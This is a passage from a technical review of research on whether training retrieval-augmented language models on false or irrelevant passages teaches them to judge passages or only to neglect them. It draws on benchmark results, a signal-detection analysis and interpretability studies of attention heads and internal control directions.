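| Outcome reward, compared within each question | 52.14 |
| Outcome reward, compared across the batch | 41.12 |
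| Three rewards in random order | 48.09 |
| Three rewards in a fixed order | 33.51 |
| Three rewards with the scheduler, compared within each question | 54.54 |
| ARMOR | 63.85 |

Rewarding only the outcome did not improve on the supervised stage. Rewarding the judgments improved the model, but only with the scheduler. With training in random order, the same three rewards left the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning. None of these versions removes only the passage-label reward, so it is unclear how much of the final 11.7 points comes from learning to assess passages and how much from learning when to search.

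ARMOR's lead over other reinforcement learning methods is less informative. Search-R1 scored 26.84 and RAG-RL 42.56, but both started from the original model, without ARMOR's supervised stage. That stage alone was enough to beat them. Wang and colleagues left it out of their training because its format would have conflicted with theirs.

In a further test, the model received five passages, with a varying number of bad ones. It still answered 69 percent correctly when four of the five were bad. When all five were bad, it matched or beat direct answering without retrieval, so it came close to robustness in the sense used here. Its large gains over closed-book answering in the main test show that it wasn't simply ignoring the passages. But ARMOR's three labels all describe how useful a passage is to the question, and none marks a passage as false, so a cast list that names the wrong actor as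 Jason would look golden.

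## Does the training teach selection or general neglect?

Training on bad passages could make a model give fewer wrong answers in at least four ways. The model may learn to judge passages and reject irrelevant or unreliable ones. It may rely less on all passages, which is general neglect. It may accept only passages that agree with what it already remembers. Or it may recognise the bad passages by traces of how researchers made them, such as surnames that no longer match or the style of the language model that wrote them.

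Selection and general neglect would both raise the score on a test made only of bad passages. Four other kinds of test passage can help show what the model has learned. A true passage might contradict the model's memory, like the 2015 cast list for *General Hospital* that names Billy Miller as Jason. A passage about an invented entity, such as a soap opera that doesn't exist, leaves the model with no memory to use. A fluent false passage might be a well-written profile of the wrong actor, with no leftover details about the right one. Fan fiction about the show would be a new kind of noise for a model trained only on random and name-swapped passages.

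| If the model... | True, but contradicts memory | Invented entity | Fluent but false | New kind of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| judges passages | Follows it | Follows it | Rejects it only if something gives it away | Mostly rejects it |
| neglects all passages | Often ignores it | Often guesses or refuses | Often ignores it | Often ignores it |
| accepts only what agrees with memory | Rejects it | Follows it | Rejects it if it remembers another answer | Rejects it if it remembers another answer |
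| recognises how bad passages were made | Follows it | Follows it, unless it resembles the bad training passages | Follows it | Is misled as easily as before |

No column separates all four. The fluent false passage is a particularly poor test of judgment, because a model that ignores every passage may do better on it than one that reads carefully. If the profile answers the question and the model knows nothing about the show, even careful reading gives the model no reason to reject the profile.

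Judging a passage also involves two different skills, judging whether it is relevant and judging whether it is true. A model that judges only relevance should follow the false profile, because the profile is on the subject and answers the question. KAFT trains models to do this. Rejecting the profile requires judging whether it is true, which takes some other source of information. A real model may combine several behaviors, for example judging relevance well but still leaning towards its memorized answer.

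### Sensitivity and bias

Psychologists have a similar problem when they test whether people can hear a faint tone. Someone who less often reports a tone that wasn't played may hear better, or may just have become more reluctant to report anything. Signal-detection theory separates the two by also counting how often the person reports the tones that were played. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies this method to language models deciding when to act, and the method also works for models deciding when to follow a passage.

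Let $H$ be the rate at which a model follows good passages and $F$ the rate at which it follows bad ones. Then

$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A rate of 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 1.28 and 20 percent becomes −0.84. The sensitivity, $d'$, is how well the model tells good passages from bad ones, and it is zero if the model follows both equally often. The bias, $c$, is how reluctant the model is to follow passages of any kind. It rises as the model follows fewer of them.

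Suppose that before training, a model follows 90 percent of good passages and 60 percent of bad ones. These numbers are invented, as are the two possible training results in the table.

| | Follows good passages | Follows bad passages | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| After training, selective | 88% | 20% | 2.02 | −0.17 |
| After training, neglectful | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 |

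Both trained models follow bad passages a third as often as before, so a test on bad passages alone would give them the same score. The selective model's sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell good passages from bad, has doubled, while the neglectful model's has not improved. The neglectful model follows fewer bad passages only because it now follows all passages less readily. With sensitivity at its original value, a model that followed only 20 percent of bad passages would follow 57 percent of good ones.

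The small drop in sensitivity from 1.03 to 0.84 may not mean much. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts came from an AI, and the researchers changed only what share of the texts the prompt said were AI-written. This mostly shifted the models' bias, as the theory predicts, but sensitivity also changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

A more serious problem is that the formulas assume good and bad passages vary equally in how convincing they look to the model. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested a similar assumption on three models over 168,000 trials of factual judgment. The slope he estimated would be 1 if the assumption held, but it was between 0.52 and 0.63 for instruction-tuned models. With a slope of 0.6, the model in the example could become more reluctant to follow passages in general, and follow 20 percent of bad ones and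 73 percent of good ones. Its calculated sensitivity would then rise from 1.03 to 1.47, even though it was no better at telling good passages from bad.

If a model follows more good passages and fewer bad ones after training, greater reluctance to use passages can't be the only cause, because it would lower both rates.

The calculation also needs passages whose influence on the answer can be detected. If the model remembers Burton and the cast list names Burton, we can't tell which source a correct answer came from. This is one reason few of the results so far settle the question. RetRobust's scores with good search results rule out complete neglect on two of its datasets, but its test passages weren't designed to contradict the model's memory. RAAT's tests always include a golden passage, so they can't show what the model does when its only passage is false. KAFT's ablation is more useful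 because each kind of bad passage mostly affected only one of its two scores. A change in overall reliance on passages should have raised one score and lowered the other.

### How far a prompt can move the bias

Knowing how much the rate of following bad passages changes without training helps show whether training lowered it. Jeripity Venkata's experiments with single false sentences give a baseline. He argues that earlier studies mixed up three situations, which he calls regimes. In the first, the model sees only a document that contradicts its memory. In the second, the document competes with an answer the model has already stated. In the third, the task specifies which source the model should use.

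For the second regime, Jeripity Venkata first had the model answer the question, then wrote in the same conversation that a new source disagreed. For the third, he warned the model that the document might contain errors and told it to use its own knowledge instead. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. The last column is based on 100 of the 450 questions.

| Model | False sentence alone | After stating its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
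|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

One instruction cut the rate at which GPT-5.5 followed false passages from nearly 100 percent to 6 percent, a larger change than most of the training methods have achieved. But the instruction tells the model to disregard the document whether or not it is true, so the model would probably also have rejected a true sentence that contradicted its memory. Because every sentence in the study was false, there is no rate for following true ones, and sensitivity can't be calculated without it. The instruction doesn't seem to have made the models better at judging documents, though the study can't rule that out.

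The models resisted false answers more often when the subject was famous. After stating its own answer, Claude switched to the false one for 95.3 percent of the most obscure subjects and 71.7 percent of the most famous. When told to use its own knowledge, it gave the false answer for 11.8 percent of obscure subjects and none of the famous ones. The sentences all had the same simple form, so the difference probably came mainly from the strength of the model's memory. That fits the third explanation, in which a model accepts claims that its memory doesn't contradict. This policy is often sensible because models know famous facts better, but it would also lead a model to reject a true correction to a famous fact.

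"Untrained" here means only that Jeripity Venkata didn't fine-tune the models. They are commercial or instruction-tuned, and their makers may well have trained them on conflicting documents.

### Mixing golden and distracting passages

*Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on distractors makes a model use good passages less. The researchers fine-tuned five open models on about 3,000 questions from each of five datasets, using the true answer as the target. One version of each model was trained only on golden passages. In other versions, 20 or 50 percent of the examples had a distractor in place of the golden passage. The distractor was whichever of the top ten search results shared the fewest words with the answer, so it was usually on a related subject.

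The table gives results for a fully fine-tuned Llama-2-13B. Scores are word recall against the reference answer. The closed-book scores come from a version trained and tested without passages.

| Dataset | Closed-book | Golden-only training, golden passage | Golden-only training, distractor | Half-distractor training, golden passage | Half-distractor training, distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
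| AmbigQA (general knowledge) | 49.9 | 80.0 | 15.9 | 76.8 | 43.1 |
| ePQA (Amazon products) | 53.8 | 81.3 | 44.7 | 79.1 | 54.0 |
| Musique (several steps) | 18.8 | 46.8 | 9.8 | 52.3 | 14.7 |
| SciQ (science) | 60.3 | 76.3 | 38.5 | 84.0 | 53.6 |
| TopioCQA (conversations) | 44.6 | 69.9 | 25.2 | 69.0 | 39.4 |

Adding distractors to the training data raised the score with distractors on every dataset. The score with golden passages fell by about three points at most, and it rose on Musique and SciQ, even though the model had trained on half as many golden passages. Each test set had only 200 questions, so small differences could be chance. But if the model had learned to neglect all passages, its scores with golden passages should have moved towards its closed-book scores, and none moved far in that direction. On AmbigQA, a 20 percent share of distractors gave this model nearly all of the benefit,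 with scores of 77.2 and 43.3.

On AmbigQA, much of the mixture's benefit came from reversing the harm done by training on golden passages alone. Without fine-tuning, but told in the prompt that the passage might not help, Llama-2-13B scored 81.0 with golden passages and 41.2 with distractors. Training on golden passages alone cut the distractor score to 15.9, and training on the mixture restored it to about its original level. On ePQA, training on the mixture improved on the model without fine-tuning, raising the golden score from 51.1 to 79.1 and the distractor score from 42.9 to 54.0.

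General neglect therefore explains these results poorly, but a rule based on memory is harder to rule out. On AmbigQA, golden passages supplied roughly 60 percent of what the closed-book model was missing after golden-only training, and 54 percent after training on the mixture. Distractors removed about 68 percent of the closed-book score after golden-only training, and 14 percent after the mixture. These look like the two rates needed for sensitivity, and they suggest a large improvement. But golden passages can raise the score only on questions that the model couldn't answer from memory, and distractors can lower it only on questions that it could. A model that answered from memory when it had an answer, and otherwise copied from the passage, would get a similar result without judging the passage.

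The best evidence for selection comes from ePQA, a dataset of questions about particular Amazon products. The model rarely has a relevant memory for these questions, so if it used passages whenever memory failed, it would copy from the distractors. After training on the mixture, distractors did not hurt its performance, which suggests that it judges relevance. However, most ePQA questions are yes-or-no, so a model can score fairly well by learning which answer is more common and giving it whenever the passage doesn't help, though it would still have to detect when that is the case.

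Shen and colleagues conclude that separate relevance judgments can be unnecessary, because models learn to handle distractors from the final answers alone. Their results support this fairly well for irrelevant text, but none of their bad passages was false, and the test distractors came from the same procedure as the training ones. The golden passages came with the datasets while the distractors came from a search system, so the model may also have learned to tell them apart by length or formatting. The study can therefore rule out much of the neglect explanation, but it doesn't show whether the model judges a passage's relevance or recognizes its source.

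### KAFT-style training on other models

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports both rates the calculation needs. It compares seven techniques for changing how models use passages, including a version of KAFT, which it applies to eight open models. Its scoring matches KAFT's own targets. A model scores a point for giving the passage's answer when the passage is relevant, whether true or false, and for giving the same answer as it does with no passage when the passage is irrelevant.

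In the Natural Questions data, each contradicting passage has the right answer replaced with a plausible wrong one from a language model. The irrelevant passages came from the same Wikipedia page as the golden passage, which makes them fairly hard distractors. The table shows the six Qwen2.5 models' results before and after fine-tuning. The last two columns show the results of applying the formulas above to the published scores, with contradicting passages as the ones to follow and irrelevant passages as the ones to ignore.

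| Model | Gives golden passage's answer | Gives contradicting passage's answer | Keeps closed-book answer when passage is irrelevant | Change in sensitivity | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 44.0 → 66.1 | 41.1 → 61.9 | 22.4 → 18.5 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| 7B base | 71.7 → 76.7 | 65.6 → 68.8 | 25.3 → 41.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| 32B base | 77.3 → 79.2 | 66.7 → 69.2 | 39.7 → 46.3 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
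| 1.5B instruction-tuned | 70.1 → 51.0 | 62.8 → 45.6 | 28.2 → 42.2 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| 7B instruction-tuned | 76.2 → 59.6 | 65.0 → 52.7 | 31.0 → 48.1 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| 32B instruction-tuned | 81.4 → 71.6 | 59.9 → 64.9 | 43.8 → 42.0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The same training seems to have taught different models different things. The 7B and 32B base models used relevant passages more and irrelevant ones less, which a general change in reluctance to use passages can't produce. The two smaller instruction-tuned models showed the pattern expected from general neglect, because their answers changed less often when the passage was irrelevant but they also followed far fewer good passages. KAFT trains models to follow relevant passages, so the drop from 76.2 to 59.6 with golden passages is the opposite of the intended effect.

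It isn't clear why the two groups differ. Instruction-tuned models start out better at this task than base models of the same size, at least with golden passages, and narrow fine-tuning may overwrite some of that extra skill. The result matters because most developers start from an instruction-tuned model.

The sensitivity figures are rough. Before training, four of the six models would have had a sensitivity below zero, as if they preferred irrelevant passages. This is because the score checks the first token of the answer, so an irrelevant passage that changes only the wording counts as having changed the answer. Some passages were also mislabeled. For 14 percent of the "irrelevant" passages, at least five of the nine models that Hagström and colleagues checked switched to the correct answer after reading the passage, so it may have contained that answer. These faults affect the scores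 both before and after training, so the change in a model's sensitivity is more informative than either score alone.

The results look worse on DRUID, which pairs fact-checked claims with real web evidence labelled by people. After fine-tuning, the score with conflicting evidence fell from 23.6 to 1.8 for the 7B base model and from 57.1 to 13.2 for the instruction-tuned model. These drops could reflect severe neglect of the evidence or a lost habit of abstaining, and the benchmark can't separate the two. Most of DRUID's "conflicting" evidence is insufficient rather than contradictory, and the expected answer is "None". The trained models may have stopped giving that answer and started to say true or false every time. Their agreement with the fact-checkers' verdicts on these items rose from 57.6 to 74.8 percent for the base model and from 28.3 to 65.0 percent for the instruction-tuned model.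 The test set also has only about 17 items with irrelevant web evidence, too few to show much about how the models handle it.

Hagström and colleagues found that no technique did well with all kinds of passage. On Natural Questions and DRUID, averaged over the models, each technique gained about as much with some kinds of passage as it lost with others. Some of the large gains on their third dataset, CounterFact, which uses single-sentence facts, arose because the original prompts were weak. A better prompt alone raised the 7B base model's score with contradicting sentences from 36.0 to 97.8, while the KAFT-style training raised it to only 47.4.

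### When models mistake disagreement for irrelevance

Another technique in the benchmark, which requires no training, prompts the model to classify a passage as relevant or irrelevant and uses the closed-book answer if the passage is classified as irrelevant. On Natural Questions, the 7B instruction-tuned model kept its closed-book answer for 73.3 percent of irrelevant passages with this technique, compared with 48.1 percent after fine-tuning. It followed contradicting passages about as often (52.2 percent, compared with 52.7 percent after fine-tuning).

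Hagström and colleagues found that models often judged a relevant sentence from CounterFact irrelevant because it was false, reasoning that "X is Y, not Z", even though the prompt had told them to ignore their own memory. Qwen2.5-7B recognised 99.2 percent of the true sentences as relevant but only 10.7 percent of the contradicting ones. GPT-4.1 recognised 99.5 and 82.1 percent, and Cohere's Command A, which specialises in retrieval, classified nearly all of both correctly.

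This is close to a direct observation of the third explanation. A model can appear to judge relevance while checking whether a passage agrees with its memory, and a researcher who tested it only on true passages and irrelevant ones would not notice. Labeling false passages as irrelevant in training could make the model more likely to confuse relevance with agreement.

The gap between acceptance of golden and contradicting passages was much smaller with longer passages. Given whole paragraphs from Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 80.7 percent of golden passages and 76.1 percent of contradicting ones. The single sentences also contradicted very well-known facts, such as which country Athens is the capital of, so it was reasonable to distrust them but not to call them irrelevant.

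Memory seems to matter after KAFT-style training too. The more confident a model was in its closed-book answer, the more likely it was to keep that answer when the passage was irrelevant. On Natural Questions, the rank correlation was 0.37 without any technique and 0.47 after fine-tuning. Training may have partly taught models to trust strong memories. Or the models may have rejected irrelevant passages equally well in all cases but had no stable answer to return to when their memory was weak.

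### Examples that the model could answer anyway

Training on good passages can also teach a model to neglect the passages it is given. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) followed three models of about 7 billion parameters through instruction tuning, the general fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. At intervals, they gave the models text that contradicted well-known facts or phrases. The tests used altered biographies, passages about fictional world events, and instructions to finish a famous saying with the wrong word, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy".

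The models followed the text more often early in training, then less often. For Llama-2-7B, the average across the tests rose from about 30 percent to 60 percent, then fell to around 35 percent. Meanwhile, its scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reading kept improving, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the change. The fall often began before the model had seen all the training data once, which makes ordinary overfitting an unlikely cause.

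Goyal and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for why the models became less willing to accept a passage with the wrong capital. They removed every example that mentioned a country or its capital, about 5 percent of the data, and the decline remained, so new facts from the training data weren't the cause. They then kept only examples with some input text, and it still remained. The decline appeared even when they trained on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word.

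Removing the quarter of examples whose answers the model could already predict best without the passage did stop it. A model that can already name the country Lionel Messi plays for doesn't need a summary of his career to answer that question, just as it didn't need the undoctored Warsaw Pact passage. It does need the passage when the question is about a table of scores that wasn't in its training data.

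Their explanation concerns which examples have the most influence at each stage of training. In a simplified one-layer model, the score of the correct answer is approximately

$$\alpha_{\text{passage}}\,v_{\text{passage}}+\alpha_{\text{subject}}\,v_{\text{subject}}$$

where each $\alpha$ is the attention the model pays to that part of the input, and each $v$ is how strongly that part points to the answer. The subject, "Messi" for instance, points to whatever the model remembers about it. Suppose the passage always contributes 2, and the subject contributes 4 for a known fact and 0 for an unknown one. These numbers are invented. With attention split evenly, the scores are 3 and 1. Moving a tenth of the attention to the passage lowers the known fact's score to 2.8 and raises the unknown one's to 1.2. The two kinds of example therefore pull in opposite directions.

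Early in training, the unknown facts have the larger losses, so they influence the model most and it learns to use the passage. As it gets better at this, those losses shrink, and the known facts gain influence and shift attention back towards the subject. Goyal and colleagues prove that this reversal happens in the simplified model under certain conditions, even when at least half of the examples need the passage. In Llama-2-7B, average attention to the passage also rose and then fell, but they don't claim that this caused the change in its answers.

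RetRobust kept only training questions that GPT-3 could answer closed-book, which raises the share that other models can answer from memory. According to Goyal and colleagues, pairing such questions with golden passages also encourages a model to neglect the passage. A developer could keep only examples where the answer is in either the passage or the model's memory, but not both, so that golden passages go with unknown facts and distractors with known ones. But a model could then succeed by checking its memory first, without ever judging the passage. To prevent this, the training data also needs examples where the model knows an answer but should follow the passage instead, such as KAFT's counterfactual ones.

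Goyal and colleagues added counterfactual examples, made by swapping names in Natural Questions passages. When these made up about a tenth of the data, the model followed altered biographies much more often, but it did no better on the famous sayings, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76 to 62 percent. At about 1 percent of a larger dataset, the examples made little difference. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* also adds counterfactual examples to its training data for the same reason.

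The lack of any gain on the sayings suggests that the model learned something specific to swapped names, but this evidence is limited because finishing a saying with the wrong word has little to do with reading a passage. The fall on SQuAD is more worrying because every answer there is in the passage, so a model that had simply learned to trust passages should have improved. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the swapped examples discouraged answers that agree with known facts. If so, the model may have learned to avoid the answer it remembered, which would help on swapped passages but cause errors when the passage supports that answer.

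Their main result could reflect lower sensitivity or only a change in bias, because they measured how often models followed contradicting text but included no irrelevant text that the models should have ignored. The rising reading scores suggest that the models could still read passages but had become less inclined to prefer them over memory. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) supports that view, though it studies a different cause. Its published version reports that instruction-tuned models make less use of supplied text when the input has the usual chat formatting, and links this to a bias about the roles in a conversation. Examples that depend on the supplied text were rare in all three instruction datasets it examined, and adding a marker to them during training improved performance on tasks that need the text. If formatting and a marker can change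 the behaviour this much, the models probably still have the ability to use supplied text.

The fall also isn't necessarily damage, because a model that relies on its memory when a passage contradicts a famous fact will often be right. Goyal and colleagues accept that the best balance between memory and the passage depends on the use.

### Learning to repeat whatever the input mentions

Training can also go wrong in the opposite direction. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) asked models questions such as which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to apply the premise and recall that the tower is in Paris. If the premise is instead that New York is in Canada, the model should ignore it and answer "France".

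A model can fail in two ways. In context-ignoring, it answers from memory as if the premise weren't there, which resembles general neglect. In context-overfitting, it follows the premise even when it is irrelevant to the question, as a model that relies on every retrieved passage does with distractors.

The tests of large models used yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing gives 50 percent. GPT-4o and GPT-5 got at least 90 percent right when the premise agreed with common knowledge. Accuracy fell to near 50 percent when the premise contradicted it, for example by stating that heavy rain makes deserts expand. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples barely helped with contradictions, though it raised accuracy to about 90 percent when the premise only added something new. The fine-tuning also helped GPT-4o ignore irrelevant premises, but the same kind of training made Llama-3.1-8B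 worse at ignoring them.

These models' extensive earlier training may have rewarded sticking to known facts. To remove that influence, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a random network of invented facts. The models learned the facts well enough to combine two of them into an answer they had never seen. The researchers then fine-tuned them on equal numbers of three kinds of question, in which the premise changed the first step, changed the second step or was irrelevant.

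The models quickly learned to repeat whatever entity the premise mentioned. This gave high accuracy when the premise changed the second step, because the new entity was then always the answer. Their results on relevant premises changed as training went on, but they didn't learn when to ignore the premise and never did well when it was irrelevant, even though a third of the training examples had irrelevant premises.

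Yamin and colleagues tested whether any fine-tuning might have damaged the stored facts. They fine-tuned the same models to write out the intermediate steps of ordinary questions, with no premise, and accuracy reached 100 percent. The facts were therefore still available and the models could learn a new format, so the trouble came from having to override some facts while keeping others.

This experiment can distinguish neglect from indiscriminate copying, and it found copying. But it doesn't test whether a model can judge quality, because a premise that begins with "if" is neither reliable nor unreliable, and the model only has to work out whether it is relevant. The fine-tuning examples also used starting entities from only a fifth of the network, and the models were far smaller than any that answer questions from retrieved passages. Shen and colleagues' models, which had billions of parameters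 and used ordinary text, did learn to ignore irrelevant passages from a similar share of examples.

The small models could also learn selective use. When Yamin and colleagues mixed the same kinds of question into the original training instead of adding them afterwards, accuracy approached 100 percent even on the kind that the models found hardest. Accuracy rose faster when the questions were marked with a special token. The failure therefore seems to come from teaching the skill late and from narrow data. Few developers of retrieval systems can repeat a model's original training, but they can vary the fine-tuning examples. Yamin and colleagues did not test whether broader fine-tuning would have been enough.

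## What the training changes inside the model

Test scores often can't show whether a model has learned to ignore only bad passages or to rely less on all passages. Researchers can also examine the numbers the model computes while it reads, and sometimes change them. They might look for a detector, which is an internal signal that differs between good and bad passages, or a dial, which is a setting that makes the model rely more on any passage or more on its memory. A model can have both, but to use passages selectively it would need the detector to control the dial.

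### How a passage reaches the answer

A transformer, the kind of network used in most current language models, represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3-8B), each of which adds to them. The model predicts the first token of its answer from the final hidden state of the last input token. A passage can affect that prediction only if information from it reaches that hidden state.

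Attention moves the information there. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token $j$ a score for how much it matters to the current token $i$:

$$s_{ij}=(W_q x_i)^\top W_k x_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are hidden states, and $W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned weights. The second formula, called softmax, turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The head then adds information from all these tokens to $x_i$, in proportion to their weights. If a head gives most of its weight to "Billy Miller" in the 2015 cast list, that name becomes a more likely answer to who plays Jason. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) describes earlier work which found that only a small share of a model's heads copy from long inputs in this way.

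Stored knowledge mostly comes from another part of the layer, the feed-forward network, which consists of units called neurons and processes each token separately. When the model reads "Jason" and "*General Hospital*", these networks can add information about Steve Burton, which attention heads then carry to the last token. The model usually answers with whichever of the two names ends up with the higher probability.

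If an attention head attends strongly to a false name whenever the model gives that name, that shows only a correlation. A causal test changes only the head. For example, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) multiplies a head's attention to the false answer by a chosen factor to see whether the model's output changes.

### Heads that follow the passage

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) looked for the attention heads that determine the outcome of such conflicts in the base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models. Every prompt contained a false claim, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and ended just before the answer. Terse prompts stated the claim in one sentence, while coherent prompts supported it with several sentences of invented evidence. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

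| Model | Terse, base | Terse, instruction-tuned | Coherent, base | Coherent, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Instruction tuning made the models reject terse false statements far more often, but they still followed most of the coherent ones. The claims were equally false in both forms, so the models weren't detecting falsehood.

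The coherent passages also repeated the false answer three to five times and ended with an explicit question, so coherence may not fully explain the difference. The prompts also lacked the chat formatting that instruction-tuned models normally receive. The missing formatting may help explain why these models rejected terse statements while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accepted nearly all of Jeripity Venkata's single false sentences, though those two models are also much larger.

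To test which heads matter, Pandere and colleagues replaced the output of the five heads that most favoured the passage's answer with its average value. In the base models, this lowered the rate of following terse false statements by 31 points for Llama, 41 for Qwen and 83 for Gemma. Doing the same to random heads in similar layers changed the rate by 3 points or less on average. This is good causal evidence that a few heads carry much of the passage's influence. Removing five heads that favoured memory raised the rate by 8 to 20 points.

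Of the ten most influential heads in each base model, eight or nine were also in the top ten after instruction tuning. Pandere and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning "gates" an existing circuit, changing how strongly the same heads act, rather than building a new one. The experiment shows that the heads matter in both versions, but not that a change in their strength caused the shift towards memory. The shift could have started in earlier layers that feed them.

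This is only indirect evidence about training on bad passages. Instruction tuning covers many tasks, and Pandere and colleagues used published models without training any. RetRobust and KAFT train a model specifically to handle bad passages, so they might strengthen a detector that general instruction tuning is unlikely to build. Or they might just weaken the heads that copy from passages.

### A single direction that works as a dial

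The clearest causal evidence for a dial comes from Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on passages that contradicted common knowledge, with an instruction either to ignore the passage or to use only the passage. They then looked for one direction $u$ in the hidden state at layer 16 that stored this choice. A direction is a fixed pattern across the thousands of numbers in the state, so how far the state lies along it is a single number. To test the direction, they removed the instruction and set that number by hand:

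$$\tilde h=(I-uu^\top)h+c\,u$$

The first term removes the hidden state $h$'s value along $u$, and the second replaces it with a chosen value $c$. Given a passage stating that London is the capital of France, the model should answer "London" when $c=6$ and "Paris" when $c=-6$. It answered correctly at both settings for 83 percent of test items, compared with 95 percent with the written instruction.

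The same direction also worked in the ordinary instruction-tuned model, without the special fine-tuning, where it reached 73 percent. The fine-tuning therefore seems to have used a direction the model already had. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

The dial does not track whether the passage is true. Training on bad passages could teach the model to neglect all passages, by lowering the dial's value for every input, or to use them selectively, by lowering it only when the passage is bad. Comparing the value for good and bad passages, before and after training like RetRobust's, would test this fairly directly. Minder and colleagues trained with explicit instructions and left it to future work to study models that adjust the dial themselves.

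### Can a model detect a bad passage?

In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) recorded the hidden state of the last input token in three larger models, none of which they had trained on bad passages. In Llama 4, inputs with random passages formed a separate group by layer 23. Inputs with hard distractors stayed mixed with those containing golden passages until much later, and the two groups still overlapped at the last layer. This fits the finding that models ignore random passages much more easily than hard distractors.

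The evidence is correlational, as it was for the separate group that RAAT's counterfactual inputs formed. The last hidden state also reflects what the model is about to write, so the separation between passage types may partly reflect an upcoming refusal, not just recognition of a random passage. When given a random passage, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B refused 97.6 percent of the TriviaQA questions that it could answer without one. The base version still correctly answered 89.4 percent of the questions that it could answer without one, and its hidden states hardly separated by type of passage.

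If Gemma did recognise the passages as useless, that didn't lead it to answer from memory, as KAFT trains models to do.

### Adding a gate

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Context-Robust LLMs*, added a detector of their own and connected it to a correction. Their method, gated representation fine-tuning (Grft), leaves all of Llama-2-7B-Chat's weights unchanged and adjusts the hidden state $h$ at layer 7:

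$$h' = h+g(h)\,R^\top(Wh+b-Rh),\qquad g(h)=\sigma(w_g h+b_g)$$

The gate $g(h)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the correction, which is the rest of the added term. The correction can change the hidden state in only four directions. The method trains about 36,900 parameters, equal to roughly 0.0005 percent of the model's 6.74 billion. About 4,100 of the trained parameters belong to the gate.

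Zeng and colleagues trained the gate on 200 questions, half of which the model could answer from memory. The gate's label was 1 when the model could answer from memory and the passage either contradicted that answer or didn't help. The label was 0 when the passage agreed with the model's answer or supplied one the model lacked. If a passage states that Sacramento is the capital of Harding County, the target output reports a contradiction and gives both the remembered answer, California, and the passage's answer, Harding County.

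The table gives accuracy in percent. The first three columns use questions the model could answer from memory, and the last uses questions it couldn't.

| Training | Contradictory passage | Random passage | Distractor | Helpful passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 53.1 | 44.6 | 97.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights | 26.9 | 54.1 | 47.3 | 93.1 |
| Correction without a gate | 45.4 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 88.4 |
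| Gate without its own labels | 36.5 | 72.3 | 68.1 | 90.2 |
| Grft | 61.2 | 73.2 | 68.9 | 97.0 |

Without the gate, the correction helped with bad passages but lowered the score by almost nine points when the passage was helpful, as would happen if it reduced the model's use of all passages alike. Adding the gate removed that loss. The two versions differ only in the gate, so this is causal evidence that the gate makes the correction selective. The gate's value was usually close to 1 for unhelpful passages, above 0.7 for contradictory ones and below 0.3 for the others.

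But the gate learned to detect whether a passage disagrees with the model's memory, not whether it is false. The 2015 cast list that correctly replaces Burton with Miller would get the same label as a forged one. Giving both answers makes this mistake less harmful, but it also lets the model score as correct on a contradictory passage without rejecting the false answer. The training data had no bad passages for questions the model couldn't answer from memory, so the method doesn't teach it to handle bad passages on such questions.

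Zeng and colleagues built this detector, so its success doesn't show that ordinary training on bad passages would produce one. The fourth row suggests that it might not. When the gate had to learn from the target outputs alone, it worked less well with contradictory passages and lost about seven points with helpful ones, though two hundred questions may be too few. The correction worked better before about layer 15, possibly because the model looks up stored facts in its middle layers and a later change can't affect that lookup.

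### Does attention limit what fine-tuning can filter?

Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, argue that the structure of attention makes it hard for a model to learn to use retrieved passages selectively. The first half of their argument is about recognising noise. Suppose the input contains a passage stating that Bob is exhausted, followed by a question about how Bob feels. To identify "exhausted" as relevant, the model has to connect it with "Bob" in the passage and with both "Bob" and "feel" in the question. An attention head compares tokens only in pairs, so combining three or more takes several steps.

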